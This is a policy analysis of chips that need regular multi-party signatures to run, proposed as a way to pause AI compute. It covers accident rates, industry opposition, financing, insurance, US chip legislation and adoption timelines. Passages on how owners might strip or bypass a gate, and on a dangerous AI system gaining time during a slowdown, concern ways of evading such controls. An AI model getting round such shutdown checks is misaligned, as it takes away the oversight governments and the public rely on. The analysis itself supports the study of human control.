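AI chips now run chatbots, coding assistants, translation, speech recognition and parts of search and fraud detection. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that workflows built on a model could be disrupted overnight if it became unavailable. He was talking about a single provider's model, but a failed signature gate would stop most of the alternatives too.

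Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, says smaller companies, which tend to depend on the same few models, would have the least to fall back on. Many firms are also badly prepared to stop AI agents in an orderly way. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which ITPro cites, 79% had no tested means of shutting down an active agent in real time. If the chips stopped, an agent might be cut off after sending a payment but before recording it, or after moving only half of a company's files.

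Outages would disrupt training runs less. Developers save their progress regularly because hardware often fails, so they would lose only the work since the last save.

A mass expiry could also disrupt the electricity grid. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost at once, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. If all gated chips had the same deadline, missing it would remove their demand in the same second. If the chips on one regional grid used 10,000 megawatts, spreading their deadlines over 24 hours would reduce demand by about 7 megawatts a minute, which operators could handle easily.

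Each chip could use its serial number to calculate its own deadline within that day, while the signature stayed the same for all chips. This would reproduce the accidental benefit of Firefox's staggered checks, but the last chips could take up to a day longer to stop.

### Backup keys, a staged slowdown and rehearsals

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places in case keys are lost. Each copy is another target for thieves, so a signer could split its backup into parts and require several officials to combine them.

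Davies suggested a standby root key but warned that it must not fail along with the main one. For gated chips, a fourth body could hold a key whose signature replaces any one missing signature, so the chips would need three of four signatures instead of all three. Using the 0.1% figure, the chance of an accidental stop would fall from 14% to 0.03% a year, but a pause would then require two bodies to refuse to sign.

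A staged slowdown could replace a full grace period. If chips ran at half speed during the extra week, owners would notice the fault at once and could give the remaining capacity to hospitals or other urgent users. Developers would also gain only half as much computing that week. The American AI Kill Switch Act similarly covers throttling and suspending a model as well as shutting it down. But a slowdown gives a dangerous AI system extra time, so the signers might want a way to skip this stage in an emergency. That would require a signed "stop now" message, which an owner could block.

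Delivering the signatures is the easiest part to protect. A 48-byte signature is 96 letters and digits long, so if the internet failed, a radio station could read it out and a technician could type it in. The chip would reject an incorrect signature, and the technician could try again. Elaborate delivery systems therefore seem less important than reliable signing.

The signers would also need to practise. The ceremony organisers keep the following day free in case something goes wrong, and they found the jammed safe because they had scheduled maintenance a day early. Signers could also add a check that Mozilla's tests lacked by keeping a few test chips with clocks set two days ahead, so that any problem with the next licence would appear while there was still time to fix it.

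Google has gone further with Chubby, an internal service that many of its other systems rely on. When Chubby had been too reliable for a while, engineers deliberately took it down briefly so that other teams would not assume it never failed. Buterin's signers could publish one licence an hour late each year, on a date announced in advance. The delay would lose about 0.01% of the year's computing on gated chips and show which chips kept running without a licence.

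## How chipmakers, buyers and cloud operators have responded

Owners might tolerate a signature that arrives an hour late once a year, but a chip that three outside bodies could stop for a year would be much harder to sell. No buyer has ever been offered one. The nearest evidence comes from arguments about kill switches and location checks, and from how buyers treat other equipment that needs someone else's permission to run. Companies' actions do not always match what they say in these arguments.

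### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is the fullest objection from a chipmaker. It came from the company's chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Reber argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers" because anyone who gained control of it could shut down other people's chips. Good security uses several layers of protection, so that no single failure stops a system. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, companies and governments worked together to remove them. Reber regards a kill switch as a flaw of the same kind, added on purpose. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's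 parking brake. He also rejects the comparison with phone features for remotely finding or erasing a device, because those are optional and the owner controls them.

Some of Reber's objections apply to Buterin's proposal. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker who disables one signer stops every gated chip, which is the single point of failure Reber warns about. The chip's owner also has no control over the signers. Reber's objection to secret backdoors does not apply, because the gate's rules would be public. He lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that contain Nvidia chips, but a scheme limited to industrial-scale AI hardware would not affect most of them.

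Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 while keeping a way to read what it encrypted. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could read a message alone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge, in under an hour, the data the government needed to find the right key. This let the user keep the encryption and lock the government out. The owner of a gated chip might similarly try to remove the gate and keep the computing. Dividing the keys did little to win buyers' trust, since both agencies belonged to the same government. Buterin's signers would have to be visibly more independent of one another than those agencies were.

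### China and the H20

Nvidia published its statement in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A week earlier, on 31 July 2025, China's cyber regulator had summoned the company over the H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. According to a press report reproduced in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator raised "serious security issues" and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

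Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 can do either. But in May, Reuters had reported that Congressman Bill Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. A buyer in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether Nvidia had already built in these features.

The American licence requirement caused the collapse in H20 sales, and Chinese pressure probably helped to prevent a recovery. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before Washington began to require a licence for them, and none to customers in China in the next quarter. The summons came only after Washington agreed in July to allow sales again. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Sales in the quarter to October were only about $50 million.

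Even that pressure had several possible motives. Nvidia's finance chief blamed politics and growing competition in China, and Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. The United States later allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. But Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The H20 case is not a usable basis for estimating how many sales a real switch would lose, because the effect of fear of a hidden switch cannot be separated from these other causes.

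Some Americans have the same fear about Chinese hardware. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, warned Congress that Chinese chips could bring "kill switches into U.S. data centers". If each side distrusts a switch the other controls, a switch that neither controls alone might be the only kind both could accept, though they might also refuse every kind.

### Location checks in public and in private

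The American chip industry has fought location checks, arguing that they may not work and would drive customers away. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed "blanket mandates" for unproven mechanisms and warned that hurried rules could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

Nvidia is a member of the association, yet Foster says its representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. He did not ask why the company had not adopted it voluntarily, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster is promoting legislation, which is a reason for caution, but his account agrees with the CAIS Action Fund's claim that Nvidia called checking location by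 software "technically feasible to develop".

The association and Nvidia could both be right, because a method that the largest chipmaker can manage may be difficult for smaller ones. Trade groups have also said that location checks need validation "at a global deployment scale" before any law requires them. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the groups oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. A signature requirement would face a stronger version of the same objection. Engineers can test it on a hundred chips and then on ten thousand, but only a worldwide scheme would show whether three signers can keep the world's chips running.

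In October 2026, Nvidia avoided MIT Technology Review's question about whether its monitoring service could help prevent smuggling, and called the diversion of its chips "a drop in the bucket". But on 30 November it announced that the service would be compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the announcement came just before Nvidia's leaders were due to testify in Congress, and that it gave no start date or precise method for checking locations. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the requirement also affects resellers, particularly in Malaysia and Singapore.

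Companies' announcements may not match their conduct. NVIDIA said it would "continue" to verify chips at customers' sites after delivery. A few days later, according to the chairman of a House committee, the company's general counsel told investigators that he knew of no such checks on the H200s it had shipped to China under licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party* reports this and says chief executive Jensen Huang had softened his opposition to laws against diversion.

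The episode suggests that political pressure can quickly change what a chipmaker is willing to require of its customers. It is weaker evidence that such pressure could make a chipmaker require regular signatures, because location reports are a small burden on honest owners and Nvidia has not softened its public position on kill switches.

### Who pays when the chips stop

Cloud companies rent out computing power under contracts that promise a certain level of service. Amazon's standard terms for rented servers promise 99.99% availability across a region each month, which allows about four minutes of downtime. If availability drops below 95%, meaning more than 36 hours of outage in a 30-day month, Amazon credits the customer for the full monthly charge.

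A two-day licence failure would pass that limit. But the credit does not cover the customer's lost business, and Amazon's terms excuse it for failures outside its reasonable control. A cloud company using gated chips would surely want a missing signature to count as such a failure. Its customers would then bear the loss, though they would have no influence over the signers either.

Large AI developers often sign multi-year cloud contracts that require payment whether or not they use the machines. Renting 16,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $280 million a year. In a one-year pause, the developer would pay that for idle hardware if the contract still required payment, and otherwise the cloud company would lose the income. The two parties to a contract for gated chips would have to agree in advance on who bears this loss, which is harder than negotiating over an ordinary outage because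 neither can shorten a pause.

#### Loans against chips

Lenders have more reason to worry than cloud customers do. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024 against its chips and customer contracts. If such a borrower stops paying, the lender can take over the contracts or seize the chips and sell them.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips for $300 million, using a $200 million loan that it repays in four equal yearly installments plus 10% annual interest on the balance. Fully rented at $2 an hour, the chips earn about $175 million a year, more than enough to cover the payments. If a pause lasts the whole second year, the company owes $65 million that year and earns nothing. The lender can seize the chips, but every likely buyer would already have idle gated chips, so they would sell for little. All the lender's other chip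 loans would be in trouble at the same time.

Lenders could respond by asking for a larger cash reserve, a higher interest rate or a suspension of payments during a pause. These are ordinary loan terms, but they would make gated chips more expensive to finance even before anyone had stopped one. The lender that accepted the Shanghai rack as collateral seems to have given little weight to the risk of remote disabling, though it may have believed, as Nvidia says, that no switch existed.

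#### Insurance

Insurers rely on customers having losses at different times. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million, and each customer has an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, it expects to pay about $100 million and can plan for somewhat more. If there is instead a 1% chance that one missing signature triggers all 1,000 claims, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer has to be able to pay $10 billion at once.

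Insurers already limit their exposure to losses of this kind. After the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, the analytics company Parametrix estimated that large American companies had lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Private insurers might cover a short accidental lapse, with a cap on total payouts, but a deliberate year-long pause looks nearly uninsurable. Governments could compensate owners instead, though that would give every government a financial reason to avoid a pause.

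### Governments that want compute of their own

Governments increasingly pay for "sovereign" compute, meaning data centres that foreign governments cannot easily control or cut off. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the ability to locate chips and disable them remotely would transfer enormous power to the United States. The essay compares this with worries about the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no kill switch as such, but it relies on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States can withhold. Sharma, writing from India, gives the example of an active defence system whose chips stop working because export rules oblige their maker to disable them.

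Even a mandatory location check raises concerns about trust and security. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* concedes that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make the American AI industry look like an arm of the state. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that sensitive government and military systems use the same chips, so an attacker who broke the mechanism could locate those systems. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that badly designed rules could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on.

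In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services and published a system for scoring them on sovereignty. The supply chain, which includes the origin of the hardware and its firmware, counted for 20% of the score, the largest share. An American-made chip would presumably lose points there whether or not it needed signatures to keep running.

Buyers' stated preferences can be a poor guide to what they buy. In a Gartner survey published in November 2025, 61% of technology chiefs in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. European providers had about 15% of their home market that year, according to Synergy Research Group, and their share had hardly changed since 2022. Spain ruled out buying the F-35 fighter jet in August 2025, whereas Denmark announced in October that it would buy 16 more, despite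 its dispute with Washington over Greenland.

Many governments also lack an alternative. Kellerman cites the European Union's goal of raising its share of chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030 and an estimate that it will reach only 11.7%. Buyers who cannot get enough advanced chips may accept conditions they dislike.

#### The attraction of an ungated chip

That could change if a competitor sold good chips that didn't need signatures. ITI (2025), a trade association for technology companies, warned Congress that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products to American allies as "tracking-free". Such advertising would be more persuasive against chips that need permission to run.

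An ungated chip, which runs without the signatures, becomes more valuable as people take the possibility of a pause more seriously. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a one-year pause, during which the rent for any chip that still works rises tenfold. A gated chip that normally earns $100 a year would then earn $98 on average, while an ungated one would earn $118, about a fifth more. Some buyers of ungated chips would be the people a pause is meant to stop. A chipmaker that adopted the gate alone would give this advantage to competitors that did not.

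### Reasons a buyer might accept the gate

Kellerman and Sharma mostly fear that one country could switch off another's machines. A device-independent signature does not allow this, because withholding it from an Indian data centre would stop the American ones too. A buyer outside the United States might therefore prefer this requirement to a licence that an American agency could refuse to renew. The buyer would still have to trust the American chipmaker's firmware, which remains the easiest way to bring back favouritism.

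Equal treatment also limits the competitive damage. If one bank's AI supplier fails, the bank's customers can move to a rival, but in a soft pause the rival banks lose their AI too. The bank still loses the service, so this reassures buyers who fear falling behind more than it reassures buyers whose daily work depends on the chips.

Supporters of location checks claim that security features can increase sales. Six companies told Congress in a letter that stronger verification would "lead to increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News text reposted on Slashdot. These companies have an interest in the outcome because they track international shipments of sensitive technology, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. The location bill's lead sponsors similarly promised new markets in a letter released by Senator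 Cotton's office (2026).

The argument makes sense for location checks because the agency that approves exports wants to know where chips end up. Buterin's signature requirement would not provide that information. It would open new markets only if a government valued the ability to pause AI enough to relax its export limits in exchange.

#### Permissions that buyers already accept

Buyers of business technology have long accepted equipment that needs regular permission. Network equipment from Cisco's Meraki brand stops carrying traffic if the customer doesn't renew an expired licence within a 30-day grace period. Nvidia itself sells software with something close to a heartbeat licence. The software divides one data-centre chip among several virtual machines, each of which has to borrow a licence from a server, for one day by default and seven days at most. If a machine cannot renew its licence,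 the software slows that machine down.

In both cases, the customer can avoid the problem by paying. Meraki's customers can also change suppliers, and Nvidia's can run the licence server in their own building or use the chip without the software for dividing it. A buyer of gated chips could not make three international bodies sign. These products show that buyers accept expiring permissions, but not whether they would accept a permission they cannot buy.

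### Whether an unused gate costs developers little

Buterin expects the scheme to burden developers little until the signers use it to shut chips down. The direct burden does look small, since checking a signature takes a tiny fraction of a second and the security circuits would add little to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The indirect burden depends on how likely people think a shutdown is.

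A site with 100,000 chips, rented out all year at $2 an hour each, earns about $1.75 billion. The table uses the accident rates calculated earlier for a 3-of-3 rule and assumes each accidental stop lasts two days. The interest and pause figures are invented for illustration.

| Source of cost | Assumption | Average cost a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental stops, no grace period | 14% chance a year | $1.3 million | 0.08% |
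| Accidental stops, one week of grace | 0.05% chance a year | about $5,000 | close to zero |
| Dearer loans | Half a percentage point on $2 billion | $10 million | 0.6% |
| A deliberate pause | 2% chance a year of losing a year's income | $35 million | 2% |

The last two rows partly overlap, because lenders would be charging for the risk of a pause. Engineers would worry most about accidents, but these cost little unless they last much longer than two days. The chance of a deliberate pause matters far more. Buterin is right that the burden is small if nearly everyone thinks the signers will never stop the chips. But once a pause begins to look likely, which is the situation the gate is for, owners and lenders start paying for it before it happens.

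The gate accounts for only part of that cost, because governments could order a shutdown by law without it. If owners already saw a 1.5% yearly chance of such an order and the gate raised the chance of a stop to 2%, the gate would add only about $9 million a year to this site's costs.

Nobody knows the real figures, and a survey would be of limited use because buyers have no experience of the product. A cloud company could get better evidence, without using gated chips, by offering the same machines under two contracts. The cheaper contract would be suspended without compensation if an independent body called a one-year halt. The smallest discount that persuaded customers to choose it would be a first market price for the risk of a pause.

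## Law and supply chains as means of requiring the mechanism

A chipmaker that added the signature check on its own would lose buyers to competitors, so governments would probably have to require it of every maker at once. They have unusual leverage because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. American law already uses that leverage against smuggling, but no current law or bill would give several countries a say in whether the chips run.

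### The few companies that make an AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips and sends the circuit layout to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures them. TSMC uses patterned plates called masks to print the layout on silicon discs called wafers. It then cuts each wafer into separate chips and joins each chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside the processor. Testers check the finished package, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build it into servers.

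Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at about 71% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 7% for Samsung and 5% for the Chinese company SMIC. In high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix had more than half the market in late 2025, and Samsung and Micron had nearly all the rest. These figures are about a year old, but no new company could have built a rival factory since then.

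TSMC in turn depends on ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, write in Mint that shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss.

| Step | Main companies | What a law could require | What inspectors could check |
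|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Put the gate in the circuit and firmware | Design files and source code |
| Chip production | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Refuse designs that lack the gate | Masks, and images of sample chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sell only to makers of gated chips | Delivery records |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Set each chip's week counter and record its serial number | Whether each chip stops without a licence |
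| Printing machines | ASML | Sell to and service only factories that admit inspectors | Sales and service records |

Only the first, second and fourth steps involve the gate itself. Memory makers and ASML cannot add a licence check to another company's chip, but they can refuse to supply a factory that leaves it out. These refusals would take effect at different speeds. A factory without memory could not finish any more AI chips once its stock ran out, while one that lost ASML's support could keep producing until its machines needed parts.

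### Checking the gate at the factory

Designers decide whether a chip has a gate, but packaging and testing may be the best place to check that the gate is there. Every chip goes through this step at one of a small number of sites, where testers already power it up and measure it. They could also set the chip's counter to the current week, give it an expired licence and confirm that it stops. This would take seconds and would catch any chip with a missing or broken gate, but not one with a hidden bypass that waits for a secret code.

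To find a bypass, inspectors have to compare the chip with the design that the signers approved. If a factory used an altered mask for one batch, they need a chip from that batch. If a designer put the bypass in the approved layout, every chip has it, so examining more chips does not help and inspectors have to study the design itself.

A wafer holds about 60 chips of the H100's size, and factories usually process wafers in lots of 25, or about 1,500 chips. At ten million chips a year, sampling one chip per lot would require about 6,700 samples. Inspectors could take chips that failed testing because of a speck of dust, since these are made with the same masks as the working chips around them.

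The imaging is harder. An electron microscope that records 100 million points a second and needs a point every 5 nanometres would take nearly four days to record one layer of an H100, which has more than a dozen layers. If the gate and the connections it controls took up 1% of the area, each layer would take less than an hour. Checking that area in 12 layers of each of 6,700 chips would keep eight or nine microscopes busy all year, not counting the time to strip each layer away.

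A compact gate is therefore much easier to audit than Petrie's thousands of blocks spread across the chip, though the blocks are harder for an owner to disable. Inspectors would also miss a bypass in the other 99% of the chip, unless all work must enter the chip through the part they examine.

In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tried this kind of comparison on four chips. They made 40 small changes to the design files so they no longer matched the chips. Their software found 37 of the changes and raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells. All three misses were on the chip with the finest circuits, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. That process is much coarser than the one TSMC uses for the H100, so the method would need a new test on a modern AI chip.

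Factories can also be wrong about whose chip they are making. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. CSIS later reported that intermediaries had ordered more than two million such parts on Huawei's behalf. Under a signature scheme, an inspector would therefore examine each new design regardless of the name on the order.

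### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which deals with locating chips, is the bill closest to becoming law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it and two other bills in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

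Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval the three bills needed agreed to put them in the final defence package. Congress had not released or passed the package by early December, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be regular site audits, sworn statements by a trusted company, or location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply. The department could vary the requirement by region and company.

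Several of the bill's provisions limit what it orders. It does not require a kill switch, or direct the department to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It also does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, or to a company like TSMC that makes chips but does not design them. These provisions don't seem to forbid the department from using its other powers, but an official who wanted to require a gate could not cite the bill as authority for it.

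The exemption for chips used in the United States matters most for a soft pause. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers they had identified, and China about 15%. Their list covered only part of the world's total, but if the proportions held for the rest, requiring signatures only for exported chips could stop at most about a quarter of the world's compute.

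The bill also lets the department waive its requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much. Such a waiver is reasonable for an export rule, but in a signature scheme it would let one government exempt its own companies during a pause.

The department would have to reassess the mechanisms within two years and could then require stronger ones within another two. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, compares the March 2026 text with the original of May 2025. The original gave 180 days for the first requirement and said that the department "shall" impose the stronger ones, which the later text changed to "may". Rehman also wants the bill to require the department to record where each exported chip is, rather than only permit it, because such records could later help verify a treaty. The Berkeley professors likewise warn that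 countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of existing chips.

The measure is light, judging by its expected cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff and $12 million between 2026 and 2031. An authority that examined thousands of chips a year under microscopes would need far more staff and money.

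### The export rules of November 2026

Export controls already apply to chip factories, which the Chip Security Act avoids regulating. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or tools. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) used this authority to set checks for chip factories and the companies that package and test chips. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise.

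A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened that presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

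This is the most useful existing model for a gate requirement. Commerce could make the gate a condition of approving a designer, which would give TSMC a legal reason to refuse ungated designs. The department has not proposed this, and its legality would be uncertain because Congress gave the department these powers to control exports, not to decide when a chip in an American data centre may run.

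The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. It also covers data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

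The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owners start serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. A government could put similar pressure on owners to install gate firmware on old chips.

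Within days, Nvidia told its server-making partners to stop shipments to four of the Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dnews. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The episode shows that a company controlling most of the supply can carry out a government's decision quickly, but the halt applied to chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered.

### Foster's licensing bill and the bills on AI models

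Congressman Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill early in 2027 that would go further than any of these measures, because it would stop a chip that lacked a licence. According to ynet, a chip would need a valid licence to operate. Infobae describes a check before the chip connects, which might mean that a chip kept offline could go on running. Foster has not published the bill's text, which would have to settle this.

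Foster's party, the Democrats, will control the House from January, which may help the bill get a hearing. It would still need approval from the Senate and the president.

Unlike Buterin's weekly signature, Foster's scheme would be a form of offline licensing, with one government deciding which chips could run.

Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act cover what developers do with their AI models, not the chips. ITPro describes two more such bills, from September 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act also aims to keep humans in control of AI. Under all of these bills the chips would stay on, as they did during the Claude shutdown. An order to one company also would not stop people from running a model they had already downloaded. These bills could make a soft pause less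 necessary, but they would not create the ability to impose one.

### What would make a national rule multilateral

Adding two foreign keys to an American licence check would be simple engineering, but the legal changes would be harder. A government that now controls a licence would have to give up the power to issue it alone, to waive it and to order the chipmaker to sign firmware that doesn't require it. It would also have to accept the check on chips at home, including those its military uses, and let foreign inspectors into the factories.

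Foster (2025), in the May talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, called for time-limited chip licences and international cooperation on licensing. A national system like his could provide the meter, the stopping routine and the tests that a multilateral one needs. It could also make the multilateral one harder to negotiate, since other governments would have reason to suspect that the United States could still shut the chips down on its own.

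The Match Act shows how the United States could get allies to comply with a rule without sharing control over it. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) gives the act's full name as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with key allies, and the administration would then impose the controls beyond American borders. The same method could oblige TSMC and ASML to work only with makers of gated chips, but Washington could presumably withdraw the requirement alone if it could impose it alone.

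A treaty could instead rely on a trade clause. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to stop importing those chemicals from countries that had not joined. This gave other countries a reason to join, and eventually every member of the United Nations did. Members of a chip treaty could similarly agree to trade AI chips, memory and the machines that print chips only among themselves.

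The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany could enforce much of such a clause, because their companies control most of the essential steps in the chip supply chain. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might have to pass a matching law instead of signing. The ozone treaty also faced easier conditions than a chip treaty would, because industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals and no government expected to gain a military advantage by keeping them.

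A December 2024 CNAS working paper suggests a gentler incentive for chipmakers. The Commerce Department would list security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. The department asked for such ideas in 2023, and the Chip Security Act would require it to recommend where chips with the new mechanisms could be exported more freely. If several governments offered the same exemption for gated chips, makers would gain sales by adding the gate. The exemption would give them no reason to gate chips that stay in the country where they are bought.

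### How long until enough chips have the gate

The wait depends mainly on how fast the world adds compute. Call the amount installed on the day the rule starts 1. If the total multiplies by *g* each year and no old chip retires, it reaches *g*ᵗ after *t* years, while the ungated part is still 1. The gated share is therefore

1 − *g*⁻ᵗ

If total compute triples each year, it reaches nine times the original after two years. Old chips then provide one-ninth of it, and chips that need signatures provide the remaining 89%. Their share reaches 90% after about 2.1 years and 99% after about 4.2.

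Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate the gated share would reach 90% in 1.9 years and 99% in 3.9 years. The earlier calculation assumed that compute doubles only once a year, and so put the 90% mark at 3.3 years. Shortages of electricity, memory or money could slow growth towards one doubling a year.

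Three changes to the formula account for the other main influences. If a fraction *r* of the old chips retires each year, the ungated share becomes ((1 − *r*)/*g*)ᵗ. If owners add the gate to a fraction *f* of old chips by firmware update, it becomes (1 − *f*)*g*⁻ᵗ. If a fraction *p* of new compute is outside the mandate, the gated share is (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*⁻ᵗ), which cannot exceed 1 − *p*.

| Growth of compute | Other assumption | Years to 90% gated | Years to 99% gated |
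|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | None | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | None | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 3.3-fold | None | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 3.3-fold | A fifth of old chips retire each year | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.3-fold | Half of old chips get the gate by update | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 3.3-fold | 3% of new compute is outside the mandate | 2.2 | Never |
| 3.3-fold | 10% of new compute is outside the mandate | Never | Never |

If 10% of production stays outside the mandate, the share with the mechanism approaches 90% but never reaches it, and is 89% after four years. Retirement and updates speed up the rise, but they cannot make up for the production left out.

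The retirement figure needs caution because an old chip in a warehouse still works. Owners retire chips when newer ones do the same work for less electricity. During a pause, when most other chips have stopped, an owner would have a strong reason to plug an old one back in. Only destroyed chips and chips sealed by inspectors should count as retired.

The timetable also starts only once every new chip has the gate, which would be some time after a law passes. If Congress and other governments all passed laws requiring the gate in mid-2027, and chipmakers took two years to redesign their chips, a 90% cut would become possible around mid-2031 and a 99% cut in 2033 at the current growth rate. These dates are optimistic, since no government has yet proposed such a law.

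### Production in China

China is the largest source of AI chips that could stay outside the mandate. SMIC makes most of the chips for Huawei, China's biggest designer, on older printing machines, because export controls keep ASML's most advanced ones out of the country. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 2% in 2027. If Nvidia supplies 60% of the world's total, Huawei's share in 2026 would be about 2.4%. Other Chinese designers would add to China's share.

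McGuire was arguing for strict export controls, so he had a reason to stress how far behind Huawei was. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has the opposite incentive and describes Chinese capacity as large enough to make smuggling insignificant. If the true share is 3–5%, a 90% cut would be possible without China, but a 99% cut would not.

Even a small share of chips outside the mandate would create a political problem. If 3% of new compute were outside it, ungated chips would make up 3.8% of the world's total after four years, and nearly four-fifths of that would be newer chips from outside the mandate, mostly in China. During a pause, Chinese companies would hold most of the AI compute still running. An American government would be unlikely to accept that, even if the pause cut the world's running compute by 96%. In practice, the scheme would therefore need China's agreement even while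 the chips outside the mandate were too few to weaken the pause much.

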